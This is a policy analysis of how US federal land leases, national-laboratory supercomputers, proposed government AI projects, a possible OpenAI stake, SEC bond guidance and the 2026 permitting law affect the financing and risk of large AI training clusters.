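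The timing of the power supply is a bigger problem. The partners say that the campus will bring its own power, but according to the Paducah American Energy Hub's fact sheet (2026), the data center and batteries could start as early as 2028 and the gas plant no earlier than 2032. Because batteries only store electricity, the campus would depend on the existing grid for up to four years unless NextEra adds other plants or finishes some of the gas units early. Big Rivers, the cooperative that will supply the campus, has 1,114 megawatts of capacity including contracts, well short of the campus's full demand. Brookfield promises that NextEra will add generation in stages as demand grows, but does not explain how that fits the 2032 date.

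Even after the gas plant opens, its capacity would exceed the campus's maximum demand by only 0.2 GW, so the surplus that the department promises the region could disappear whenever one large turbine is out of service.

The computing capacity is enough for frontier training by 2026 standards if Brookfield's customer links the chips into one machine. It is less certain to be enough when the campus reaches full size in 2031 or 2032, because the largest sites are growing quickly.

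### Savannah River: permission to negotiate

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, runs the program at Savannah River, a site that made plutonium and tritium for those weapons. On July 20, 2026, NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of power generation on the site (NNSA, 2026). NNSA said the choice "does not constitute a final lease award," so Amentum does not yet have the right to build.

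Amentum's data center partner is DC BLOX, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). No AI developer has publicly signed up. Gas would power the data center at first and nuclear reactors would follow, but NNSA gave no date for either. The gas plants alone could probably support the data center for years, so the plan for nuclear power matters little in estimating when the site could open.

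The project was still on the list of planned data centers in December, when Van Brimmer (2026) counted 12 in the Savannah River basin (*Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*).

### Oak Ridge and Idaho

On October 27, 2025, the department asked for proposals for two sites at Oak Ridge, of 95 and 150 acres. Pounds reports that companies responded before the December 1 deadline and that the department is turning them all down for now. Its spokesman, Ben Williams, gave no reason except that the department was concentrating on Kentucky and Ohio. He did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

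Size may have been a factor. The Paducah partners set aside 600 acres for a 1.8 GW data center. At that density, the larger Oak Ridge site would support 0.45 GW and the smaller one less than 0.3 GW, although a developer could build more densely. The larger site also includes 83 acres of a national historical park, on the grounds of a plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

The Idaho site has the most land but the least reported progress, and the department does not appear to have named a developer for it. Applications were due on November 7, 2025, and Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that the department expected to announce its choice on December 19. The Associated Press did not mention an Idaho developer when it reviewed the program in July 2026. The department accepts later applications on a rolling basis, so it could still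 choose one. Its preference for projects with new kinds of power supply, such as advanced reactors and enhanced geothermal plants, may be slowing the selection.

### The department's case and the local objections

The department argues that these sites already have much of what a data center needs and that the government has little other use for the land. Its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists transmission capacity, water, fiber and open land at Paducah, and forecasts 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the project would show how to build AI infrastructure "without passing costs on to surrounding communities."

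Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said he had pressed Wright to support the project after hearing from state and local officials who strongly favored it. But the state's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, said he had not been kept informed, as James (2026) reports in *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project*. Large data centers elsewhere in the state face opposition from both parties, according to Sonka (2026), in *Hyperscale data centers provoke bipartisan outrage across Kentucky*.

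Kentucky's Public Service Commission must approve the power agreement for the campus, and that requirement is probably the best protection for Big Rivers' other customers. The partners cite the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but Tamborrino notes that it is nonbinding.

Water is the main complaint along the Savannah River. Van Brimmer puts the planned data centers' power demand at 6,325 megawatts, about a sixth of it from Amentum's, and cites academic estimates that supplying them would consume at least 20 million gallons of water a day, mostly for power plants. Tonya Bonitatibus, who directs the environmental group Savannah Riverkeeper, said, "I'm not sure where they think the water is going to come from." Her objection applies to all the planned projects, not just the federal one.

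The Paducah partners expect to use less than 5 million gallons of water a day and point out that the uranium plant was designed for up to 30 million. That comparison is a little generous, since the plant closed in 2013 and the project would add to current withdrawals from the river. Their better argument is that the project would take less than 0.1% of the Ohio River's flow, even at its historic low.

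The two counties surrounding Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. Pounds notes that the moratoriums do not apply inside the city, and Williams did not cite them as a reason for the department's decision.

### What the land and the saved time are worth

The department has apparently not published a rent for any of these sites. The Paducah lease relies on the Hall Amendment, a law that lets the department charge less than the market rate. But the discount cannot be worth much for a cluster of this size, as the illustrative prices for the 785 acres show. The last column compares each amount with the $46 billion estimate for the cluster.

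| Benefit | Assumption | Value | Share of cluster cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free land at a rural price | $10,000 an acre | $8 million | 0.02% |
| Free land at the price of a top data center market | $1 million an acre | $785 million | 1.7% |
| Opening one year earlier | Customers pay 20% more than the yearly cost | $2.0 billion | 4.5% |
| Opening two years earlier | The same | $4.1 billion | 9% |

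The estimates of the value of saved time start from Epoch AI's model, in which 1.2 GW would cost $10.2 billion a year to own and run. That cost already includes a normal return for investors, so the 20 percent is extra profit, which a developer might earn while computing is scarce. An early opening would be worth much less if the market weakened. It would be worth more to a company that had already bought its chips and had nowhere to plug them in, because idle chips for 1.2 GW cost about $7.5 billion a year.

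A developer benefits from a year's head start only once, while the illustrative federal guarantee on a $40 billion cluster saved $1.76 billion every year. Even if the land is valued at $1 million an acre and the developer saves a full year, the Paducah site would be worth $2.8 billion, or about 6 percent of the cluster's cost. Brookfield would still have to raise almost all the money elsewhere.

The program is also unlikely to save a year. The department took 12 months to go from selecting four sites to selecting a developer at Paducah, and at least another month passed without a signed lease. A company that bought private land with a good grid connection in July 2025 could have been building by then. Federal sites would be faster mainly where no such land is available or where local opponents would have blocked a private project.

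Leased land is also weaker security for a loan. Brookfield can't pledge land that the government owns, so its lenders would have to accept rights over the lease and the buildings. They would want a lease that lasts longer than the debt and that they could transfer to a new operator after a default. Those terms are probably worth more to Brookfield than a low rent.

Lenders are also concerned about contamination. Federal rules for transferring land at former nuclear weapons facilities allow the department to compensate a tenant for claims over pollution the department caused, which is close to a guarantee. The Paducah cleanup will cost about $17 billion and last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The announced terms do not require Brookfield to contribute to the cleanup, whereas SB Energy agreed to pay for faster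 cleanup in Ohio.

If one of these projects failed, its private owners and lenders would lose their money and the department would get its land back, perhaps with unfinished buildings on it. A bankrupt tenant might be unable to pay to remove them, even if its lease required it to. In return for that risk, the government gets rent, a new use for old sites and some spare power for the region. It has not announced any right to computing time at Paducah or Savannah River.

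Barr described the department's role in stronger terms than the department did, crediting Wright with "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project." If lenders took that as a promise of rescue, Brookfield would have a small implicit guarantee, although the published terms contain no such promise.

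## Clusters that the US government would build or own

The Energy Department is only the landlord in Ohio and Kentucky, but it runs its own computers at its national laboratories and has announced several for AI since October 2025. The largest, Solstice, would have 100,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model by 2026 standards, but the department announced it without a price or an opening date. A federal cluster bigger than the private ones has only been proposed. The proposals usually take as their model the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

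### The laboratory machines

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes two machines for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Solstice and the smaller Equinox. A day earlier, the department had announced two machines for Oak Ridge National Laboratory with AMD, Nvidia's competitor in AI chips. The National Nuclear Security Administration plans to have Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) build two more at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico (NNSA, 2026).

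| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | $1 billion together with Discovery | Running since November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430 series, number unknown | See Lux | Delivery in 2028, operation in 2029 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Unknown | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia, first Blackwell and now Vera Rubin | Unknown | Planned |
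| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number unknown | Unknown | Planned |

Lux opened later than its partners intended. They first planned to install it in early 2026, and in July AMD expected research projects to start on it in October. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on November 20 that it was live.

Accounts of Equinox's status differ. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* described it in May 2026 as "being stood up now," but Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both Argonne machines as "in the planning stages." Amir calls Lux the first supercomputer in the department's AI program to go live, so Equinox had probably not opened by late November.

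### Who pays and who gets the computing time

The department has usually bought its supercomputers outright and given researchers time on them, but these deals are different. An Energy Department official said the department would host the Oak Ridge machines, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power (The Star, *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, 2025). AMD describes the $1 billion as a mix of private and public funding, so the department is apparently paying something, but how much is unclear. At Epoch AI's price, $1 billion would buy only about 26 megawatts of training cluster.

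The terms for using Lux are clearer. According to OLCF, the Oak Ridge center that operates it, half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to government-backed science. (A node-hour is one hour on one server, which in Lux holds eight AI chips.) The other half is for paying users. AMD will use some of that time for development and testing and offer some to partners. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, about a tenth of the machine's capacity for that period.

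Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will buy its time on Lux from the laboratory at a price that covers costs. If so, Lux reverses OpenAI's 2025 proposal, because a private company would help support a public machine by paying for time on it. The government gets half the computing and keeps control of the site. If the chips performed poorly, the government would lose whatever it had invested and AMD would lose the rest.

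Much less is known about Solstice. The department promised "shared investments and shared computing power" without saying how they would be split, and Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying, where the machine would be located and what research it would support. Argonne has since given its own campus as the location. Oracle's role has also become less certain. Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared from the material on Lux around early 2026, and Nvidia didn't mention Oracle in its May account of the Argonne machines.

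The division matters because Solstice would cost billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* puts the power demand of the original Blackwell version at 200 megawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, that version would cost roughly $6 billion. The Vera Rubin version would cost more. Its 100,000 chips, at 72 to a rack, would need about 1,390 racks. At the $9.1 million per rack that Foxconn expects, the racks alone would cost $12.6 billion, and with Foxconn's other costs the total would be about $18 billion.

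### How the machines compare with private clusters

Lux is far too small for frontier training. OLCF puts its peak at 20 exaflops (20 billion billion operations a second) at the 8-bit precision that developers now often use for training, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 has more than 100 times as many H100 equivalents.

Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of its peak speed, Lux could repeat that run in a month. It would need about two years to repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in 2026 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

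Solstice is much closer to the frontier. A Blackwell chip has roughly 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, so the original plan came to about 250,000 H100 equivalents, a little under a quarter of Colossus 2. Nvidia's figure of 5,000 exaflops for the Vera Rubin version implies another 2.5-fold increase per chip, which would bring the total to roughly 600,000 H100 equivalents, more than half of Colossus 2. The improvement may be smaller in training, because the exaflop figures appear to be for very low-precision arithmetic.

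Running for 100 days at 40 percent of its peak, the new version of Solstice could carry out about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about eight times as many as it took to train Grok 4. That would be enough for a frontier training run if Solstice opened today and researchers could use the whole machine. But if it opened in mid-2028, and the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months until then, the largest private site would have about 9 million H100 equivalents and Solstice would have about 7 percent as many.

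### The Genesis Mission

The laboratory machines belong to the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to speed up research by connecting the national laboratories' computers, data and experimental equipment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says federal commitments to expanding it exceed $5 billion (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The department announced the first 278 funded projects in July 2026.

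The $5 billion has to cover more than chips, since the program's goals include better power grids, earlier detection of biological threats, faster weapons design and AI-run laboratories. Even if the department spent all $5 billion on one training cluster, it would get only 0.13 GW at Epoch AI's price. Solstice might cost $18 billion, so Nvidia or another company would have to pay for most of it unless Congress provided more.

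Private contributions to the program have been small so far. Microsoft promised $60 million, two-thirds of it in credits for its own cloud and AI services.

The department's announcement said that researchers would use Solstice and Equinox to develop "new frontier models" for open science. But in May, Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, gave the example of an open-source model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then fine-tuned on 100,000 papers about fusion. Such a specialized model can be very useful to physicists, but it needs far less computing power than a general frontier model. Because 278 projects share the computers, the department would have to suspend most of them for months to attempt a frontier training run.

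### The call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal for a larger program came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reports that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

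The commission's recommendation did not specify who would own the machines. The commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no detailed investment strategy, so Congress could have followed the recommendation by signing contracts with AI companies. The original Manhattan Project also depended on private contractors, but the government owned the plants they ran.

Earlier that year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that the US national security agencies would become heavily involved in AGI, with the mood in Washington changing around 2026 or 2027. He made the forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the series *Situational Awareness*. The reply *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* cites electricity, aerospace and the internet as counterexamples. One commenter answered that those industries had no bottleneck like uranium enrichment, the difficult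 step in making a bomb that a government can monitor and control. A training cluster may be such a bottleneck because it is expensive, uses a great deal of power and is hard to hide.

The Genesis Mission is a science program much smaller than the Manhattan Project, to which the Energy Department has often compared AI. It is unclear whether the AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026 has money for a cluster.

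### How large a run a national project could reach

Berg and Ho, who work with Epoch AI, estimated in July 2025 what a national AI project could do if money and political support were not obstacles. They assumed that the government would start the project, combine private computing resources and spend about the same share of the economy as earlier national projects did. They did not recommend such a project or predict that it would happen.

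Their first method starts from the budget. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US output at its peak, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. Spending on NASA at the peak of the Apollo moon program was about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho supposed three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80 percent going to hardware. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar at 16-bit precision, and they expected that figure to improve by 30 percent a year. The resulting chips would run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their peak, using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed:

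0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Berg and Ho's second method starts from the chips that American companies were likely to own anyway. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and expected about $230 billion of new purchases a year, which would bring the total to 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. They say these chips could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Under the first method's assumptions, the figure is 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹. Either result would be hundreds of times larger than any training run known at the time.

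They then estimated that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 GW of electricity, less than the 8.8 GW of new gas plants due in 2027. They thought the government could use the Defense Production Act to get equipment before other buyers, and put the cost of the plants at about $8 billion.

Power is the weakest part of the estimate. The original Solstice plan needed 200 megawatts for about 250,000 H100 equivalents, and at that rate 27 million would need about 22 GW. If later chips used half as much power for the same work, the total would still be 11 GW. Berg and Ho's figure may be lower because their power calculation includes the 40 percent utilization rate, although a chip that does 40 percent of its possible arithmetic still draws much more than 40 percent of its full power. The power plants would also cost more than Berg and Ho expected. At the $3.6 billion per gigawatt planned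 in Ohio, 11 GW would cost about $40 billion.

### The estimate with 2026 figures

A project that began buying chips in 2027 would get more computing power per dollar than one that began in 2025. The table below repeats the first method with two more years of falling chip prices and an assumed US output of about $32 trillion.

| | Purchases 2025–2027 | Purchases 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget, 0.8% of output | $244 billion | $256 billion |
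| Yearly spending on hardware | $195 billion | $205 billion |
| Operations per second per dollar, first year | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| H100 equivalents after three years | 17 million | 31 million |
| Operations in a 100-day run | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |

The later project would be larger but no longer ahead of private industry. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it kept growing at that rate from the level of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, a private company would train a model with 2.1 × 10²⁹ operations in the spring of 2029, before the government had finished buying its chips. Private growth could slow, particularly if investors stay as nervous as they became in the fall of 2026. But a budget on the scale of Apollo is now less than a third of the $828 billion that five companies planned to spend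 in 2026.

A national project would therefore get ahead mainly by combining machines that companies already own. If all $828 billion went to training clusters, it would buy almost 22 GW at Epoch AI's price, or about 27 million H100 equivalents at the density of the original Solstice. Berg and Ho expected the same number of H100 equivalents from several years of purchases. They estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

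Consolidation would be expensive, though, because the government would have to compensate the owners. The $828 billion is about 2.6 percent of US output, more than three times Apollo's share. Consolidation would also take chips away from the customers whose payments help finance them. Because the chips are spread over many sites, engineers would have to make distant clusters work together on a single model.

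Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt. A government might start such a project only in a crisis, perhaps a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Buying on this scale would raise prices. Developers also need to run smaller experiments before a very large run, some of which can't be shortened by spending more money.

### Arguments for and against state ownership

The security argument is probably the one most specific to AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer, and that spies or saboteurs could undo any American lead. If so, a government that expects AI to decide military power has a strong reason to protect the clusters, but it may not have to own them. It can require guards, vetted staff and isolated networks at a private site, as it does with weapons manufacturers.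 Public ownership also doesn't guarantee strong security. Lux has the same controls as Frontier, an ordinary scientific supercomputer, and sells time to outside companies.

Ownership gives the government more control over how a cluster is used. The government could reserve it for safety research or medicine, or refuse to train a model it considered dangerous, without negotiating with a private owner. It would also keep any profit, as Altman proposed for a government reserve of computing power.

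But the same control worries people who fear a concentration of power. If one government project absorbed the leading companies' chips, whoever directed it could have the most capable AI in the world and no domestic competitor. When Sacks ruled out a bailout, he expected other frontier companies to take over from any that failed, but there would be none to take over from this project. Courts and Congress could supervise it, although keeping it secret for security reasons would make that harder.

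Opponents also fear that a national project would speed up a race with China and leave less time for safety. The commission itself used the word "racing". The risk depends largely on what China would do otherwise. Aschenbrenner thought China would probably start a formidable AGI effort anyway, in which case an American project would do little to provoke one. But if China's leaders were still undecided, a US announcement might persuade them to go ahead.

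A more practical objection is that the government would build too slowly. Lux, with a little over 4,000 chips, took almost 13 months from announcement to opening, while Berg and Ho note that xAI built Colossus in just over four. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Lux went into a laboratory with many other duties and had no emergency powers. Discovery is a clearer example of the problem. The department announced it in October 2025 and expects to operate it in 2029. If the trend holds, the record for a single site will have grown almost 50-fold by then.

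A state-owned cluster would also need money long after it opened. The three-year project in the table would buy about $614 billion of hardware. If the chips lasted six years, replacing them would cost roughly $100 billion a year, and Congress could stop paying after any election. As the sole owner, the government would bear the whole loss if better chips or methods made the cluster obsolete early.

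The people who know how to train frontier models mostly work for private companies. Berg and Ho point out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and far more human effort than expected, so chips alone would not be enough. The national laboratories can pay more than ordinary federal agencies because contractors run them, but they can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. The government would probably have to hire private AI companies to run its cluster. It would then depend on them for the project's success while carrying most of the financial risk.

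## Government shares, eased rules and the bailout dispute of 2026

A government can own part of a company that uses a training cluster instead of building one itself. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration and OpenAI discussed a federal stake in the company. The same year, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) eased the rules for some data center bonds, and Congress made energy projects easier to approve and harder to challenge in court. None of these measures commits public money to a cluster, but some critics call the rule changes a disguised bailout. That accusation became more prominent in November, after AI shares fell sharply.

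### From Intel to OpenAI

The precedent is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, so the company in effect gave up shares for money it had expected to get anyway.

In June 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described similar talks about OpenAI, with the details still undecided. On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed handing over 5 percent of its shares. *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) explains that other leading American AI companies would also put 5 percent of their shares into a government vehicle. The vehicle was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue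 and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI had already called for a "public wealth fund" in an April policy paper.

Altman argued that the plan would let the public share directly in the gains from AI. It would also have helped OpenAI politically. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) links the talks to scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and over whether Americans would benefit from the industry's high valuations. The White House had just asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's launch to a small group of approved partners, and export controls had delayed some of Anthropic's models. Public ownership of AI companies also had support on the left, where Senator Bernie Sanders had made his own proposal.

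A deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear in July whether OpenAI's rivals supported the idea. No agreement appears to have followed by early December.

### Donated and purchased shares

OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion. The stake could help pay for a cluster only if the government bought the shares rather than receiving them as a gift. The table assumes a buyer would pay the March price for new shares.

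| | Government receives 5% free | Government buys 5% in new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for OpenAI | None | $44.8 billion |
| Value of OpenAI afterward | $852.0 billion | $896.8 billion |
| Value of the government's shares | $42.6 billion | $44.8 billion |
| Value of everyone else's shares | $809.4 billion | $852.0 billion |

If OpenAI gave the government shares, wealth would move from its owners to the public, but the company would raise no money for chips. If the government bought the shares instead, OpenAI would raise enough for a cluster of about 1.2 GW at Epoch AI's price, but only 3 percent of the $1.4 trillion in commitments that Altman described in 2025. A purchase would also make OpenAI's lenders safer, because the government, as a shareholder, would take losses before they did.

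The $42.6 billion gift would be modest for the public, at $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get $5 annually. Even that would require OpenAI to start paying dividends or the fund to sell shares.

### Whether a shareholding would lead to a rescue

Lenders might treat a federal stake as a sign that the government would not let OpenAI fail. But the stake would give the government little financial reason for a rescue. Suppose OpenAI's shares had become worthless and a $40 billion federal grant would restore the company's value to $200 billion. The government's 5 percent stake would then be worth $10 billion, a quarter of the grant's cost.

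The political reasons could be stronger, particularly if the government had paid for its shares. Officials who had spent $44.8 billion would have to explain the loss, and they might prefer to spend more. If the government had received them for free, it could let the shares become worthless without losing any money it had spent. A fund that sent out yearly payments would give many voters a reason to care about AI share prices, though probably not a strong one if each payment were $5.

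If the fund owned shares in every leading company, it could tolerate the failure of one developer, especially if that developer's customers moved to the others, as Sacks predicted they would when he ruled out a bailout in 2025. But a collapse of the whole industry would lower the value of all its shares at once, when the pressure for a rescue would already be greatest.

A government shareholder could also help a company without paying anything. Federal reviews delayed several new models in 2026, and a government that owned part of the developers would profit from approving their models sooner. A 5 percent stake seems more likely to create this conflict of interest than to lead to a cash rescue, and the conflict would be harder to detect.

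### The SEC letter on data center bonds

The change to the bond rules concerns securitizations. In a typical deal, a company moves one or more data centers into a separate entity, which sells bonds and repays them with what customers pay to use the buildings. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the sponsors of asset-backed securities to keep some of the risk, generally at least 5 percent, so that they would share the losses from bad deals.

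For years it was unclear whether this rule applied to data centers, so sponsors usually followed it to be safe. On July 23, 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins, which has advised on nearly all these deals, asked the SEC's staff for an opinion. Six days later, the staff agreed that the bonds described in the firm's letter are not asset-backed securities under the relevant law.

The argument depends on the legal definition, which requires a "self-liquidating" financial asset, one that turns into cash within a limited time. A mortgage qualifies because it ends when the borrower has repaid it, but the firm argues that a data center does not, because the owner still has the building after repaying the bonds. In *Data centre securitisation*, Stan (2026) finds the reasoning coherent but stresses that the letter has no legal force. The letter gives the staff's view, which the commission neither approved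 nor disapproved.

Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) lists the requirements that no longer apply, including the 5 percent rule, a ban on certain transactions that put a deal's participants in conflict with its investors, and duties to disclose some information about outside reviews of the assets and about repurchases. The laws against securities fraud still apply.

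The loss of the 5 percent rule may change little, because sponsors typically keep 30 percent or more of the risk. On a $10 billion data center, that would be at least $3 billion, compared with the legal minimum of $500 million. Bond buyers evidently demand far more protection than the government did. *To Be Or Not To Be An ABS* (2026), by Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, a law firm that was not behind the request, adds that many existing contracts require the sponsor to keep full ownership. Those terms remain in force unless the parties change them.

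But the exemption does give sponsors some freedom over ownership. Kevin Fingeret, a partner at Latham & Watkins, said the old rules had pushed sponsors into ownership structures that did not always suit their aims (Almazora, 2026, *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*). A sponsor with a new deal could more easily sell part of its stake to other investors. It might then have less reason to care whether the bonds are sound, the problem Congress was trying to prevent.

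It is doubtful that the letter covers the financing of the largest training clusters. The collateral it describes includes buildings, land, power equipment and cooling, which can reasonably be expected to outlast the debt. That is hard to claim for AI chips, which may be obsolete in three to six years. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader points out that a campus with a single tenant may get much of its income, and possibly its value, from one long lease. It could then look more like the financial assets that the rules still cover. The Ohio campus that OpenAI plans to rent for 20 years fits this description, as do the Anthropic deals in which five years of lease payments repay the lenders for the chips.

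The market for data center asset-backed bonds is also small next to the industry's spending. Almazora reports $15.5 billion of these bonds issued in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2020. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, the 2025 total would pay for the land, buildings and utility works of about 1.3 GW of capacity. EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026) puts these bonds at 26.4 percent of the debt in 32 rated North American deals, or about $28 billion.

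If a data center in one of these deals fails, its owners lose money first, then the bondholders. Taxpayers owe nothing, but they face an indirect risk. Bonds spread the losses among more investors, perhaps including insurers and pension funds, which makes a government more reluctant to let the losses happen. Four Democratic senators, including Warren, had this concern in January 2026 and asked the Treasury secretary to have the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, investigate complex data center debt, according to Bisnow's *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt*.

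### The permitting law

Two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) and introduced it on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19 (Maloney 2026, *The AI Land Grab Behind America’s “Affordability” Bill*). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor and 11 Republicans against (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*). Trump signed it on December 3.

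The law changes four environmental statutes and gives the federal government more authority over power lines that cross state borders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). It also speeds up approval of energy projects on land and at sea. Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of five years, as Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports. The shorter deadline may be the most valuable change for lenders, because a lawsuit can stop a project after most of the money has been spent.

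Some provisions concern data centers directly, including protections for utility customers, according to *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026). The law firm Orrick titled its summary *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). The shift is presumably meant to make data centers pay more of the cost of the power lines they need. If it works that way in practice, the law would require some of what the Ratepayer Protection Pledge only asks companies to do.

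Getting power sooner could still be valuable to AI companies. Under the assumptions used for the Kentucky site, including that customers pay 20 percent more than the yearly cost, opening a one-gigawatt cluster a year early would be worth $1.7 billion, or 4.5 percent of its price. No one yet knows how much time the law will save. Projects already under construction will gain little because they have most of their permits.

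The shareholding and the two rule changes compare as follows:

| | Donated OpenAI shares | SEC staff letter | Permitting law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the cluster it helps pay for | None | Buildings, land, power and cooling equipment | None directly; power may arrive sooner |
| Public money committed to clusters | None | None | None |
| Who bears the loss if a cluster fails | Owners and lenders; the state's free shares lose value | Owners, then bondholders | Owners and lenders; perhaps utility customers, if new lines go unused |
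| What the state gets | 5% of OpenAI | Nothing | More energy projects, if the law works |
| Could it help a frontier training run? | No, the gift brings in no money | Possibly, but campuses with one tenant may not qualify | Yes, where power is what delays the cluster |

### The "covert bailout" argument

On November 25, between the two votes in Congress, The Nation published an argument against the bill, *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026). Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer concede that the bill does not explicitly require taxpayers to rescue AI companies, but argue that it is still a bailout because governments can bail out an industry in less visible ways.

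The distinction between overt and covert bailouts comes from Cheryl Block, a law professor who classified government rescues after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. An overt bailout supports distressed businesses with cash, credit guarantees or similar aid. A covert bailout supports them through looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition, in a form that hides its purpose and who benefits.

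Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer count the permitting bill as one in a longer series of favors, along with the SEC letter, federal contracts with AI companies, and a White House request on November 12 that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They describe public financing of the industry as a slow injection of cash. In their view, the companies wanted lasting protection before a Democratic majority took over in Congress in January.

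There is good evidence that data center companies wanted the bill. *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026) compares the bill with a letter that an industry coalition sent in September 2025. The coalition asked for faster environmental reviews, limits on states' power to block projects over water quality, and quicker approval of transmission lines, paid for by the customers who benefit. Johnson finds that each demand matches a part of the bill. Other opponents interviewed for *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway'* (Chow, 2026) said the bill would encourage gas-powered data centers.

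Supporters reply that the law is general policy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law* (2026), speaks for a coalition of nearly 1,000 business organizations that wanted faster permits for infrastructure of all kinds. Sweeney (2026) explains in *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that homebuilders followed the bill because it affects federal reviews of housing. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even environmental groups fighting the bill considered its transmission reforms vital to American climate goals. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democrats who wrote the bill, said he wanted more renewable energy, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026).

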